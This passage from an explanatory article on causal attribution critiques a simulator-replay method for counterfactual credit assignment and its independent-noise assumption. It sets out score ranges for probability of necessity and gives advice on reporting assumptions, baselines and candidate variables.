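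The third benchmark is a chain in which every move must be right, and a shortcut at each step gives about half the reward for reaching the end. Every program started with a recording of one success. All the existing methods failed on chains of 15 steps. The new method did better, but only when it also trained more on the episodes with the largest credits. It used 16 replays per episode, so it needed fewer episodes but no less simulation time overall. It also did worse on the longest chains, where a replay with random changes almost never reaches the end.

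These are small test problems, and Li and colleagues list trials on standard video-game and robotics benchmarks as future work. They also acknowledge that the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which rules it out for most real events, such as forest fires.

### Noise that the data cannot check

A simulator shows what tends to follow each move but not, by itself, what would have followed a different move on this occasion. To work that out, Li and colleagues assume that the random influences on different moves are independent. This means that how things turned out after one move is no evidence about how they would have turned out after another. The replay therefore draws a new reward whenever the move changes.

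They argue that the assumption does not restrict the game, because we can always write a causal model with independent noise that produces the same probabilities. This is true, and such a model is enough for finding the best policy. But other causal models that produce the same probabilities can give different scores.

In an example from Li and colleagues, a coin flip adds either 100 points or 0, and the program adds 1 point by making the right move. They say the move's effect is always 1, which is right if the coin stays the same when the move changes. But their replay procedure would flip the coin again. After a total of 101, the replay without the right move gives either 100 or 0, so the move's effect averages 51. After a total of 1, the effect averages −49.

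The same thing happens in the skill-or-luck benchmark if we follow the procedure as printed. The luck reward arrives at the second step. The second move has no influence on it, but changing that move makes the simulator draw the reward again. The move therefore gets credit for a lucky win and blame for an unlucky loss.

Across many coin flips, 51 and −49 average out to 1, so training can succeed even if the individual scores are wrong. The benchmark results support the method as a way to train programs, but they are weak evidence that it explains a particular episode correctly.

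Applying the same assumption to the earlier examples shows how much the scores depend on it. With independent noise, the probability of necessity for a single cause is the probability that the outcome would be absent without that cause. The table treats each cause as the only candidate.

| Cause | Lowest score that fits the data | Score with independent noise | Highest score that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
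| The cause with rates of 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.675 |
| Lightning, dryness unknown | 0.896 | 0.941 | 0.99 |
| The trader's decision | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Alice's flu shot | 0 | 0.081 | 0.9 |

The lowest score is correct if the cause never works in opposite directions for different people, which was true of lightning and the flu shot in the original models. Independent noise gives a different score for both, and makes the shot partly responsible for Alice's flu. For the trader, independent noise gives ¼, which is wrong in both original models.

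Admissibility is judged within a given model. The score of 0.081 is admissible because, in the model with independent noise, the shot could have made a difference.

### Checking a score before relying on it

Anyone who reports a counterfactual score from data should give a range, along with the assumptions that produced it. If the range includes zero, the data don't show that the factor made any difference. An investigator who narrows the range by assuming monotonicity should explain why the factor could not have had the opposite effect.

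We can sometimes rank two causes even when the ranges of their scores overlap. For example, if the same unknown quantity affects both scores so that one is always a quarter larger than the other, their ranges might be 0.25 to 0.375 and 0.20 to 0.30. These overlap, but the first cause scores higher in every model that fits. It is better to find the lowest and highest possible difference between the two scores, which the two neural models can do just as well.

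The score also depends on the baseline, which is the population the case is compared with. The range of 0.45 to 0.675 uses a population in which 90% of people lack the cause. If only 40% of people in the same town lack it, and the outcome rates are the same there, using the town as the baseline gives 0.2 to 0.3. Both ranges are correct, but a reader needs to know which baseline the investigator used.

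The scores can depend on which candidates are included, so the calculation is worth repeating with other reasonable sets. Adding an intermediate variable halved the score of the trader's decision, and in the bank example, adding "fails a check" broke the tie between Alice's gender and her credit. If a conclusion depends on whether such a variable is included, the report should show the results with and without it.
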